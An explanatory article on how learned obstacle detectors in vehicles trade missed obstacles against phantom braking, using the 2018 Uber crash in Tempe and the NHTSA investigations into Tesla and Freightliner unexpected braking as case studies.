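# Algorithmic blind spots and sudden braking: how learned obstacle detectors fail in rare situations

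## How a robot decides that there is something to brake for

Obstacle detection means working out whether something is in a vehicle's way, using data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Ordinary cars need it for automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes without the driver when a collision seems imminent. Robotaxis, self-driving trucks and warehouse robots need it whenever they move. Most such systems are built around a detector, a model that has learned from labelled examples to turn sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position, a label such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score.

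Collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevent many crashes. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) cites an American insurance-industry study in which cars with both systems had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. But detectors make two opposite errors. A miss, when the detector reports a real obstacle too late or not at all, can end in a crash or a violent stop at the last moment. A false alarm, when it reports an obstacle where there is none that matters, can end in an unjustified stop, known as phantom braking.

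### From one frame to the brakes

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) reduces the process to "perceive, plan, act". Most real designs divide it more finely. In the classical layout described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), perception software finds objects and estimates their positions and speeds, prediction software forecasts their paths over the next several seconds, a planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and a control layer turns that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands. According to *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, modular systems typically detect objects in each frame and then link the detections over time into tracks. A track provides an object's speed and direction, which a single image lacks.

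Data moves through this chain in one direction, so a later stage cannot recover what an earlier one discarded. The amount discarded is easiest to see in a small system. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) built an emergency brake for a driving simulator and published every setting.

The front camera delivers ten images a second. An off-the-shelf detector draws boxes around objects in each image and gives each box a label and a score. The braking module keeps a box only if the score exceeds 0.5 and the label is person, bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus, train or truck. It therefore discards even a clearly visible fallen tree, unless the detector mislabels it as one of these seven. The module then projects the middle 40% of the box's bottom edge onto an imaginary flat road to get the object's distance and sideways offset. It ignores everything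 more than 1.3 metres to either side of the planned path and keeps only the nearest remaining object. This reduces the scene to one number, the gap *d* between the bumper and that object.

The track is one second's worth of such gaps. A straight line through them gives the closing speed *c*, and from *d* and *c* the module works out how hard the car must brake:

g = d − 2.5 m − 0.4 s × c

required deceleration = c² / 2g

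The 2.5 metres are the gap that should remain after braking, and the 0.4 seconds allow for delay. The module brakes when the required deceleration exceeds 3 m/s² or when *g* reaches zero. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary one. When they are 46 metres apart, *g* is 37.5 metres and the required deceleration is exactly 3 m/s², so braking starts just inside that distance. The calculation relies on a crude prediction that the obstacle will keep moving as it does now.

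With the same settings, a single missed detection resets the track, which then needs six new samples. A miss at the 46-metre mark therefore delays braking by about 0.6 seconds, or 9 metres, and raises the required deceleration to nearly 4 m/s². This kind of rule, which makes the vehicle wait until an object has appeared for several frames, is called a persistence gate. It protects against momentary false alarms but copes badly with flicker, a detection that comes and goes while the scene hardly changes. Flicker can also do harm after braking starts. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) warns that a sudden drop in confidence might make the software release the brakes too early.

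### Which errors matter

Most detection errors don't affect braking. Oboril and colleagues call an error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's decision, either by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or by preventing a necessary one. A phantom car in a neighbouring lane may change nothing, but placing a real car 20 metres too far away can be as bad as missing it.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) shows how small an error can determine whether a car needs to brake hard. In its example, a car is travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car must start slowing at 3 m/s² immediately if that vehicle is in the lane, but does not need to brake hard if it is on the side of the road. The two positions are five metres apart, which is about 3% of the distance to the vehicle.

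How long an error lasts also matters. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a recorded street scene in which the detector missed a vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames. Avoiding a collision by braking would have required the hardest braking on the paper's scale, although a gentle lane change would also have avoided it. A false alarm in the same scene called for only mild braking in any one frame, but it lasted 24 frames and was the most disruptive of the false alarms because the lost speed added up.

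### The confidence threshold

A detector usually proposes many more objects than the street contains. It marks each one with a box and a score, and the software discards any box that scores below the confidence threshold. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, ran a common camera detector over 21,831 street images with the threshold set near zero and collected 3.34 million boxes, about 153 per image. The table uses invented scores to show what happens when an engineer changes the threshold.

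| Score | What is really there | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | Car | found | found | found |
| 0.81 | Cyclist | found | found | found |
| 0.66 | Reflection in a shop window | false alarm | false alarm | dropped |
| 0.58 | Pedestrian | found | found | miss |
| 0.44 | Shadow of a bridge | false alarm | dropped | dropped |
| 0.35 | Person behind a loaded cart | found | miss | miss |
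| 0.21 | Steam from a drain | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| **Total** | | **0 misses, 2 false alarms** | **1 miss, 1 false alarm** | **2 misses, 0 false alarms** |

The scores of real obstacles and phantoms overlap, with the reflection scoring higher than two real people. A threshold low enough to detect the person behind the cart also accepts the reflection and the shadow, while one high enough to reject the reflection misses both people. One threshold could remove both errors only if every real obstacle scored higher than every phantom. A better detector or a second sensor might achieve this, but moving the threshold cannot, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

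*Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026) reports this trade-off between misses and false alarms on an instrumented golf cart. The cart's radar must report an object in three consecutive updates before the camera checks the patch of image where the object should be. The check uses no learning and scores the patch by the share of its pixels that lie on an edge. One of the researchers labelled 317 patches by hand, 159 of them obstacles. A threshold of 0.025 produced 1 miss and 80 false alarms, while 0.080 produced 29 misses and 24 false alarms. At 0.150 the check missed more than half of the obstacles. The team chose 0.025. In road tests, the cart braked in all 33 staged threats, but also in all three staged runs where the objects stood outside its path.

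Lowering the threshold also has a limit. Taylor and colleagues found that for 11–18% of objects, their detector proposed no matching box at any score, so no threshold could have detected them. To limit misses to 20% of objects, they had to accept between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image, depending on the weather and light, with the most at night. Most vehicles could not drive if they braked for even a small fraction of these false alarms.

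### Rare errors and very many frames

A camera running at ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If one frame in a million contained a false alarm bad enough to set off the brakes, this would happen about once every 28 hours of driving, or roughly once a month for someone who drives an hour a day.

The number of needless stops also grows with the size of the fleet. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) counts over 3.8 million hours that passengers spent in the company's robotaxis that year. At the supposed rate, those hours would contain about 137,000 needless stops. *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh) puts the fleet at more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025, and 3,000 vehicles on the road together would produce 108 such stops an hour. The rate is an assumption and does not describe how Waymo's software performs. If each of the 3,000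 vehicles drives ten hours a day, holding the whole fleet to one needless stop a day requires a rate of about one false alarm in a billion frames.

This calculation wrongly assumes that errors are independent from frame to frame, when in fact they come in runs. Oboril and colleagues point out that in 1,000 frames, a single miss lasting 500 frames and a hundred misses lasting five frames each give the same error rate, though they have very different effects on the road. If false alarms come in runs of ten frames, one bad frame in a million means one event about every 278 hours. Each event lasts a full second, which is long enough to pass many persistence gates.

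The risk from a miss also depends on the chance that it comes at a dangerous moment. From drone recordings of German motorways, the same researchers estimated that a car spends about a fifth of its time close enough behind a slower or braking vehicle for a miss to matter. Human drivers on those roads have an accident with severe or fatal injuries about once in 130,000 hours. To go 100,000 hours between such accidents, an automated car can have at most one severe miss in 20,000 hours, or one in 720 million frames at ten frames a second. An academic lidar detector tested on 1.4 hours of recordings had three. This count assumes the worst case, in which every vehicle ahead is standing still, and a commercial system with several kinds of sensor should do far better, but three misses in 1.4 hours is still very far from one in 20,000 hours.

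Nobody can check rates this low simply by driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* aims for one accident from such causes in a billion hours, and estimates that a direct test would require recording 3.3 million cars for a year. It instead proposes building three separate sensing systems and letting the majority decide. If each one errs with probability *p*, the vote errs with probability at most 6*cp*², where *c* measures how far the errors coincide and equals 1 when they are independent. With *p* at one in 100,000 and *c* at 1, the result is below one in a billion. This result depends on *c* staying small. The paper argues that it does because cameras and radar fail for different reasons. That is plausible for bad weather and metal clutter, but a scene that confuses two of the systems at once removes much of the benefit of voting.

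### What a needless stop costs

If no threshold removes both errors, somebody has to decide how many false alarms one avoided miss is worth. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle, which is to choose whichever prediction has the lowest expected cost. For a vehicle, let *p* be the probability that an obstacle is there, *H* the cost of hitting it and *S* the cost of a needless stop. Driving on costs *p* × *H* on average and braking costs (1 − *p*) × *S*, so the vehicle should brake when

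p × H > (1 − p) × S, which is the same as p > S / (S + H).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) bases the threshold on how much worse a collision is than a needless stop. The vehicle should brake at a 1% chance of an obstacle if a collision is 99 times as bad, but wait for a 25% chance if it is only three times as bad.

The rule works only with calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of the boxes given a value of 0.3 must be real. Calibration tends to get worse when conditions change. Taylor and colleagues fitted a model that converts a detector's outputs into probabilities. It was accurate on ordinary street images, but in fog, 17% of the boxes it rated at about 9% were real, so a vehicle following the rule would have ignored some obstacles that it should have braked for. Raw detector scores are even less reliable as probabilities. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity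 of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* reports that researchers commonly use thresholds of 0.70 to 0.80. If these scores were probabilities, such thresholds would imply that a needless stop is two to four times as bad as hitting the obstacle, which is almost certainly not what anyone intends.

A second difficulty is that the rule treats the present frame as the only chance to act, whereas a vehicle usually gets several. When the obstacle is 100 metres away, waiting a tenth of a second for another frame adds almost no risk. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) counts the chances as *rf*/*v*, rounded down, for a vehicle that travels *r* metres at *v* metres a second and takes *f* measurements a second. At ten measurements a second, a robot moving at 1 m/s gets 100 chances in ten metres, while a car at 130 km/h gets two.

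The consequences of needless braking also depend on speed. A warehouse robot moving at walking pace down an empty aisle can stop in well under a metre. It loses a few seconds and nothing runs into it, so *S* is close to zero and under the rule it should stop even when an obstacle is unlikely. On a motorway, *S* includes being hit from behind. Oboril and colleagues considered a car at 130 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² because of a false alarm lasting one second. A following car at the same speed hits it hard enough to cause severe injury only if it is less than 20 metres behind, a gap of just over half a second. Most needless braking on a motorway should therefore end without a serious crash. But some drivers follow that closely, and a longer false alarm also endangers drivers farther back.

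Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who work for the supplier Mobileye, wrote in 2018 that the industry tuned automatic emergency braking for extremely few false alarms and accepted more misses as a result, and that the systems typically braked only one to two seconds before impact. They wanted cars to brake earlier and more gently. A gentle needless stop does less harm, which lowers *S* and lets the engineer accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. A more recent design still favors few false alarms over few misses. In the simulated crossing collisions of *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), a last-resort brake fired needlessly in 1.12% of harmless trials and failed to fire in 24.2% of avoidable crashes. Railways put even more weight on avoiding false alarms. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023)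 makes avoiding false stops the primary goal and timely detection the secondary one. It also replaces the yes-or-no miss rate with the distance at which a system will have detected a given share of obstacles.

The simulated car of Hiratsuka and colleagues shows the trade-off between missing collisions and braking unnecessarily. Their first settings would have braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but also in 29 of 46 sampled runs in which nothing went wrong. Stricter settings caught 29 of the 41 collisions and braked in 19 of 62 clean runs. With the stricter settings in place, the number of scenes with a collision that was the car's fault fell from 35 to 12 out of 150, while the number in which another vehicle hit it from behind rose from 15 to 25. The competition they had entered did not treat being hit from behind as the car's fault, which in effect set *S*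 low, but the researchers say these collisions would be a severe hazard in real traffic.

### Three faults that look alike

The software may brake needlessly because it detects something incorrectly, makes a wrong prediction about a real object, or responds wrongly to a correct detection. These errors need very different repairs, even though the resulting stops seem much the same to a passenger or a driver behind.

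In a wrong detection, the object list does not match what is on the street. Such errors caused most of the needless braking under the first settings of Hiratsuka and colleagues. The detector correctly labelled real cars parked along the kerb but put them in the wrong place. When the camera viewed a car at an angle, the lower corners of its box stuck out past the wheels and into the planned path. The team trimmed the boxes and narrowed the corridor, but this contributed to 6 of the 12 remaining at-fault collisions, in which obstacles about two metres to the side entered the narrower corridor too late or never.

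A car can brake because of a wrong prediction even when the detector's list of objects is correct. For example, the detector may correctly report a cyclist standing still at a junction, but if the prediction software forecasts that the cyclist will ride out, the car brakes hard. Raising the confidence threshold would not help, because the cyclist really is there and should get a high score.

In a wrong response, the list and the forecast are both sound, but the planner or the controls do the wrong thing. Hiratsuka and colleagues had to design one such fault out of their system. After an emergency stop, control would have returned to a plan made before the braking. The points on that plan would have been far ahead of the slowed car, and the controller would have accelerated hard towards the obstacle to catch up with them. The module now holds the car's speed for one step and forces a new plan.

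Telling these faults apart requires the vehicle's internal records of the object list, the predicted paths, and the planner's commands. *MoDitector* (2025), a testing method for driving software, uses the same division and searches for failures in one module at a time. Newer end-to-end systems make this harder, because a jointly trained network may go from camera image to driving plan without producing an object list. Hiratsuka and colleagues added an emergency brake to one such system. Without the brake, the car ran into something ahead in 77 of 300 simulated runs, and in 64% of those collisions the model's last plan included no slowing down. The researchers suspect that the model relied too much on the car's own recent motion. The plan alone does not show whether the model failed to detect the vehicle ahead or detected it and did not react.

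## Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself along Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's self-driving division had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own sensors and software, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The car was still going 39 mph when it hit her.

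A wrong label, a wrong prediction and a wrong response all played a part in this crash, and the public record is detailed enough to separate them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the software's records from Uber. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* uses this data to list the label and predicted path that the software gave Herzberg at each step. Investigators also had data on the car's motion from Volvo's own control modules, and it matches Uber's data, according to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

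### The last 5.6 seconds

Herzberg was walking from the median on the car's left towards the kerb on its right. The car was travelling in the right-hand through lane at just under the 45 mph speed limit. There was no crosswalk at that point, but street lamps lit the road.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
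| 5.2 | 44.6 | other (from lidar) | standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | standing still, partly in the car's path |
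| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | along the car's own lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | unchanged |

The software used the label "other" for objects it could not identify. It listed Herzberg as an object from 5.6 seconds before impact, so it did not miss her in the ordinary sense. But her label kept changing and was never "pedestrian", and until 1.5 seconds before impact the software never predicted that she would enter the car's path.

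At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software registered Herzberg as a motionless, unidentified object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer past her on the right. She was walking to the right, and the software first detected an emergency at 1.2 seconds, when she had moved far enough to block the planned route. The car slowed slightly over these seconds because it was due to turn right at the next junction, not in reaction to her.

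### How a new label erased her movement

To predict an object's path, the software chose a label, assigned a goal typical of that label, and combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to generate several possible paths. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. This was a sensible way to predict most traffic, but it depended heavily on the label being right and staying the same.

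Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions. With only one position to go on, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the label then lasted for a few tenths of a second, the software combined this very short history with the goal for a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane, until the label changed again and the history was lost. The radar's first estimate of her speed did not help, because the software counted the lidar detection 0.4 seconds later as a new object.

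If Herzberg walked at 1.5 m/s, she moved less than half a metre sideways in the 0.3 seconds between the "vehicle" label, 4.2 seconds before impact, and the first lane prediction. A vehicle drifting within its lane might move as far. Between 5.2 and 1.5 seconds before impact, she moved about 5.5 metres, more than the width of a lane. If the system had kept her earlier positions when it changed her label, they would have shown an object crossing the road, whatever its type.

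The label "other" caused a further problem because it came with no goal. The software assumed that an object with this label would not move, and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was already directly in the car's path. That works for a box lying on the verge, but it delays any reaction to a person walking towards the lane until she has reached it.

Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians no goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while it kept labelling the person a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software could not label anyone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The NTSB is less clear about this. The analysis in its final report says that the software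 could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they would jaywalk, while another passage attributes the missing label to the absence of a crosswalk. Neither passage explains which features of the scene made the detector switch between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object.

People often crossed away from crosswalks in Tempe. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber trained them for it, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. The combination of a person on foot, a bicycle beside her, darkness and a wide road may have been rare, however. The software needed a stable label to handle a person crossing the road, and this combination kept it from settling on one.

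Some safety engineers questioned whether a car needs to know what an object is before avoiding it. In a mailing-list message titled *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (Driscoll, 2019), Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell proposed that only two classes matter for now, things that are dangerous to hit and things that are not, such as blown snow or plastic bags. He was replying to Peter Ladkin, who had pointed out that Uber's system could not brake for an object simply because it was on a collision course, since the constant relabelling left no reliable course to examine.

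An object's label helps predict what it will do next. A parked van and a child at the kerb may both be motionless, but the child is much more likely to step into the road. In Tempe, the system used the label in place of measured movement when it should have used both. A planner could have kept the measured path and used the label only to widen the range of possible next moves.

### A one-second hold on the brakes

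When the software finally recognised the emergency, it did not brake. Uber had programmed a delay called action suppression, which worked as follows.

The software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so a limit on it makes the brakes come on gradually. In an emergency, the software held back any planned braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could also take over during that second.

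If the danger remained after one second, the software checked whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

Under these rules, the car would almost never brake hard for a real obstacle. The system treated a situation as an emergency only if braking within the limits could not resolve it. After another second at nearly full speed, an obstacle still in the path would be even harder to avoid. The car would therefore brake hard only if the obstacle had moved or another path had opened up. The NTSB concluded that ruling out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable had made the tests more dangerous.

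Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. Action suppression worked much like a persistence gate, but it acted after the planner had already identified an imminent collision, when a one-second delay was far more dangerous.

The concern about false alarms was reasonable, because a car that brakes needlessly can be hit from behind. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a commentary on the crash, suggests that the software should require more certainty before braking when another vehicle is close behind and less when the road behind is empty. The software would in effect keep reassessing how dangerous a needless stop would be, which a car with sensors on all sides can do better than a human driver.

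It is much harder to establish how often Uber's cars braked needlessly. According to CityLab (2018), an internal report showed that during one week in March 2017, a year before the crash, the cars in Arizona averaged two miles between "bad experiences", a category that included braking too hard. The category does not separate false alarms from clumsy braking for real obstacles. In BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith cautioned against judging the programme's progress on a single week.

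Early accounts of the crash described the mechanism differently. In May 2018 a leak to the newsletter *The Information*, quoted in *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system*, attributed the crash to settings that made the software too ready to ignore harmless objects such as floating plastic bags. The same month, KQED reported the NTSB's preliminary finding that Uber did not enable emergency braking under computer control, to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". The later NTSB documents fit the reading in *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* that the software treated every obstacle that called for emergency braking as a possible false alarm, rather than dismissing Herzberg in particular as one. Employees also told Business Insider that Uber had turned emergency braking off partly to impress its chief executive on an upcoming demonstration ride.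 The NTSB's reports give only the false-alarm explanation, although the two motives could easily have coexisted.

During that one-second delay, only the safety driver could do the emergency braking, but the software gave no warning when the delay began. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been streaming a television show on a phone, and looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

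### When the brakes had to come on

The two limits are enough to work out the last moment at which Uber's software could have stopped the car. At 45 mph, or 20.1 m/s, the deceleration needs 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to build up to its maximum. The stop therefore has a part in which the braking grows and a part in which it is constant:

distance while braking builds up = 20.1 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 = 25.9 m

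speed after the build-up = 20.1 − (5 × 1.4²) / 2 = 15.2 m/s

distance at full permitted braking = 15.2² / (2 × 7) = 16.5 m

The total stopping distance is about 42 metres. A car at 45 mph covers that in 2.1 seconds, so braking had to begin about that long before impact. The car travels more than half of the stopping distance before the brakes reach their permitted maximum.

At that moment, the software's most recent prediction was of a bicycle travelling along the next lane. It first placed Herzberg partly in the car's path 0.6 seconds after the deadline and detected the emergency 0.3 seconds later. The car had detected her 3.5 seconds before the deadline, leaving ample time to stop, but none of its predictions in that time called for braking.

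Action suppression removed the car's chance to slow down, but by then the car was already too close to stop within Uber's limits. If it had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact and kept within both limits, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The reduction would have been so small mainly because of the jerk limit, since the braking would barely have reached its maximum before the impact.

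The next table shows how much the limits mattered. The second row uses the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted after the crash and assumes the 7 m/s² limit stayed the same. The third uses the Tempe police's estimate that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road, and ignores the time the brakes need to build up force.

| Deceleration | Jerk | Stopping distance from 45 mph | Latest start before impact |
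|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 5 m/s³ | 42 m | 2.1 s |
| 7 m/s² | 20 m/s³ | 32 m | 1.6 s |
| 9 m/s² | no limit | 22 m | 1.1 s |

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. That was far too late to stop under Uber's rules, though stopping was close to the limit of what the car could physically do. Brakes take a few tenths of a second to build up force, so the car probably could not have stopped in time, but it could have hit Herzberg at a much lower speed. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, estimated in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* that braking throughout the last 1.3 seconds could have cut the speed from 43 to 24 mph. That requires an average deceleration of about 6.5 m/s², which the old jerk limit ruled out. Under the new jerk limit, braking from the 1.2-second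 mark gives an impact speed of about 23 mph.

A full stop is also a stricter requirement than avoiding the collision, because Herzberg was walking out of the car's path and a slower car would have given her more time to clear it. Volvo simulated its own automatic emergency braking (AEB) system with 20 variations of her walking speed and angle. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because she had time to walk clear. In the other three, the impact speed fell below 10 mph. The system was standard equipment on the car, but Uber disabled it during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritize commands from two systems.

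Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours the system. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian function was designed to work. The final report therefore also cites a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, which drove the same model at the correct speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. This is better evidence that the factory system would have helped, though a test track cannot reproduce every detail that led Uber's detector to misclassify the pedestrian.

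### The fleet's earlier crashes

Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind and 8 times from the side. In two others, pedestrians damaged a stationary test car.

A test car hit something in only two of the 37 incidents. In one, the safety driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. In the other, the safety driver had not taken control, and the car hit a bollard that stuck out from a bicycle lane into its lane. The bollard was a familiar object, but it was bent out of its usual shape.

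The NTSB's summary does not establish that phantom braking caused the 25 rear-end crashes. It does not include how many of the test cars were braking at the time, or what they were braking for, and cars waiting at red lights also get hit from behind. Attributing the crashes to false alarms would require the software's records for each crash and the rate of such crashes among ordinary cars on the same streets.

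### The repairs and a rerun of the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and changed several parts of the design before resuming. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk. Uber gradually shortened the one-second delay while testing the effect, then removed the delay entirely. It also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

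Uber's internal audit had also recommended an independent system that would brake automatically when a collision was imminent. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, so that Volvo's automatic emergency braking could stay on during automated driving. This was perhaps the most robust fix, because it did not depend on Uber's software labeling obstacles correctly.

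Uber then ran a September 2018 version of its software on the data from the crash. According to the company, the new version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path, started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, and avoided the collision.

If that account is right, the sensors had collected enough information to recognise her in time, and neither the darkness nor the sensors' range made the crash inevitable. The rerun supports little beyond that. Uber produced the new version in the six months after the crash, knowing how the old one had failed, so passing this one test is weak evidence that the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian. Because the new version also contained changes besides the repairs, the result cannot show which changes made the difference.

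The rerun also could not show how often the software brakes needlessly, since software that braked for every shadow would have avoided this crash too. It did not test the repair to the tracking history, because the new detector apparently labeled the pedestrian correctly and kept that label. A more demanding test would have forced the label to keep changing, as it did in 2018, and checked whether the car still predicted the crossing. It would also have run the same software on many hours of uneventful driving and counted the needless stops.

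After its cars returned to the road in December 2018, Uber told the NTSB that removing action suppression had not increased hard braking for false alarms. But the cars were then driving on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car with the new jerk limit can stop in about 11 metres, so it can wait until an object is close and easier to identify. The Tempe car had been travelling at 45 mph, where stopping within the same limits takes 32 metres. Uber's result does not establish how often the new software would have braked for false alarms at that speed.

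## Braking for nothing: Tesla cars and Freightliner trucks

Uber held back its test cars' emergency braking because it feared needless stops. Drivers of ordinary cars and trucks have reported thousands of needless slowdowns. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle defects and recalls, opened separate investigations into Tesla cars and trucks from Daimler Truck North America, which makes the Freightliner and Western Star brands. In both cases, drivers describe sudden braking on fast roads with nothing in the way. NHTSA identified no collisions among the Teslas and closed that case in June 2026. Of the 347 truck reports, 24 involve a crash and one involves a death.

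### Slowdowns in the sun

NHTSA opened the Tesla investigation on 16 February 2022. The opening summary, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), records 354 complaints over nine months and covers an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Owners reported rapid braking at highway speed, often several times in one drive. The closing summary, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 incidents, nearly all from Tesla's records.

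In a typical report, the car lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds. Many drivers described sunny weather and shadows on the road. They saw no vehicle ahead in their lane, and they usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely.

Those figures range from mild braking to about the hardest a car can brake on a dry road. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², while losing 20 mph in one second is almost 9 m/s². One owner, quoted in FenderBender's *NHTSA Requests Tesla Response by June 20 on 'Phantom Braking'*, reported slowing from 80 to 69 mph in less than a second, a deceleration of at least 4.9 m/s². WHYY's *Tesla faces another US investigation* reports that another owner told NHTSA the braking varied from a slight loss of speed to full emergency braking.

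The reports concern adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead, and the Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features. NHTSA treats the problem as separate from automatic emergency braking (AEB), which stays active whether or not these features are on and sounds a warning when it brakes. Cruise control slows a car many times in an ordinary drive, mostly gently, so its designers can accept more false alarms than the designers of an emergency brake can. This may help explain why there were so many incidents and so little damage, though Tesla's braking thresholds are not public.

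### Cameras without radar

In May 2021, shortly before the complaints began to climb, Tesla started delivering the Model 3 and Model Y in North America without radar, leaving eight cameras to support Autopilot and some of the safety features. Tesla said the cars would rely on "camera vision and neural net processing", according to an announcement quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Stuck in Reverse?* (2021). Claims Journal (2021) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had called radar one of the last "crutches" the company wanted to drop. In response to the change, Consumer Reports withdrew its top rating from the affected cars, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety planned to do the same, according to Krisher (2021).

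Removing radar could plausibly cause more false alarms. Radar measures an object's distance by timing the echo of its radio waves, and its speed by the shift in their frequency. A camera system has to infer both from the image. It can misclassify a shadow across the road as a solid object, but a shadow returns no radar echo, so a system that compares the two sensors can treat the missing echo as evidence of a false alarm.

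Shadows were not the only apparent trigger. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety probe*, which carries a Washington Post report, says that about a third of the slowdowns happened on two-lane roads or highways in situations such as a truck approaching in the distance. Braking for a real truck is a different fault from braking for a shadow. The detector may have placed the truck a few metres too far to one side, or the prediction software may have forecast that it would cross the centre line. In July 2024, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* asked Tesla which target the car had detected in each incident. The closing summary does not report the answers, so nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can sort the incidents into errors of detection, prediction and response.

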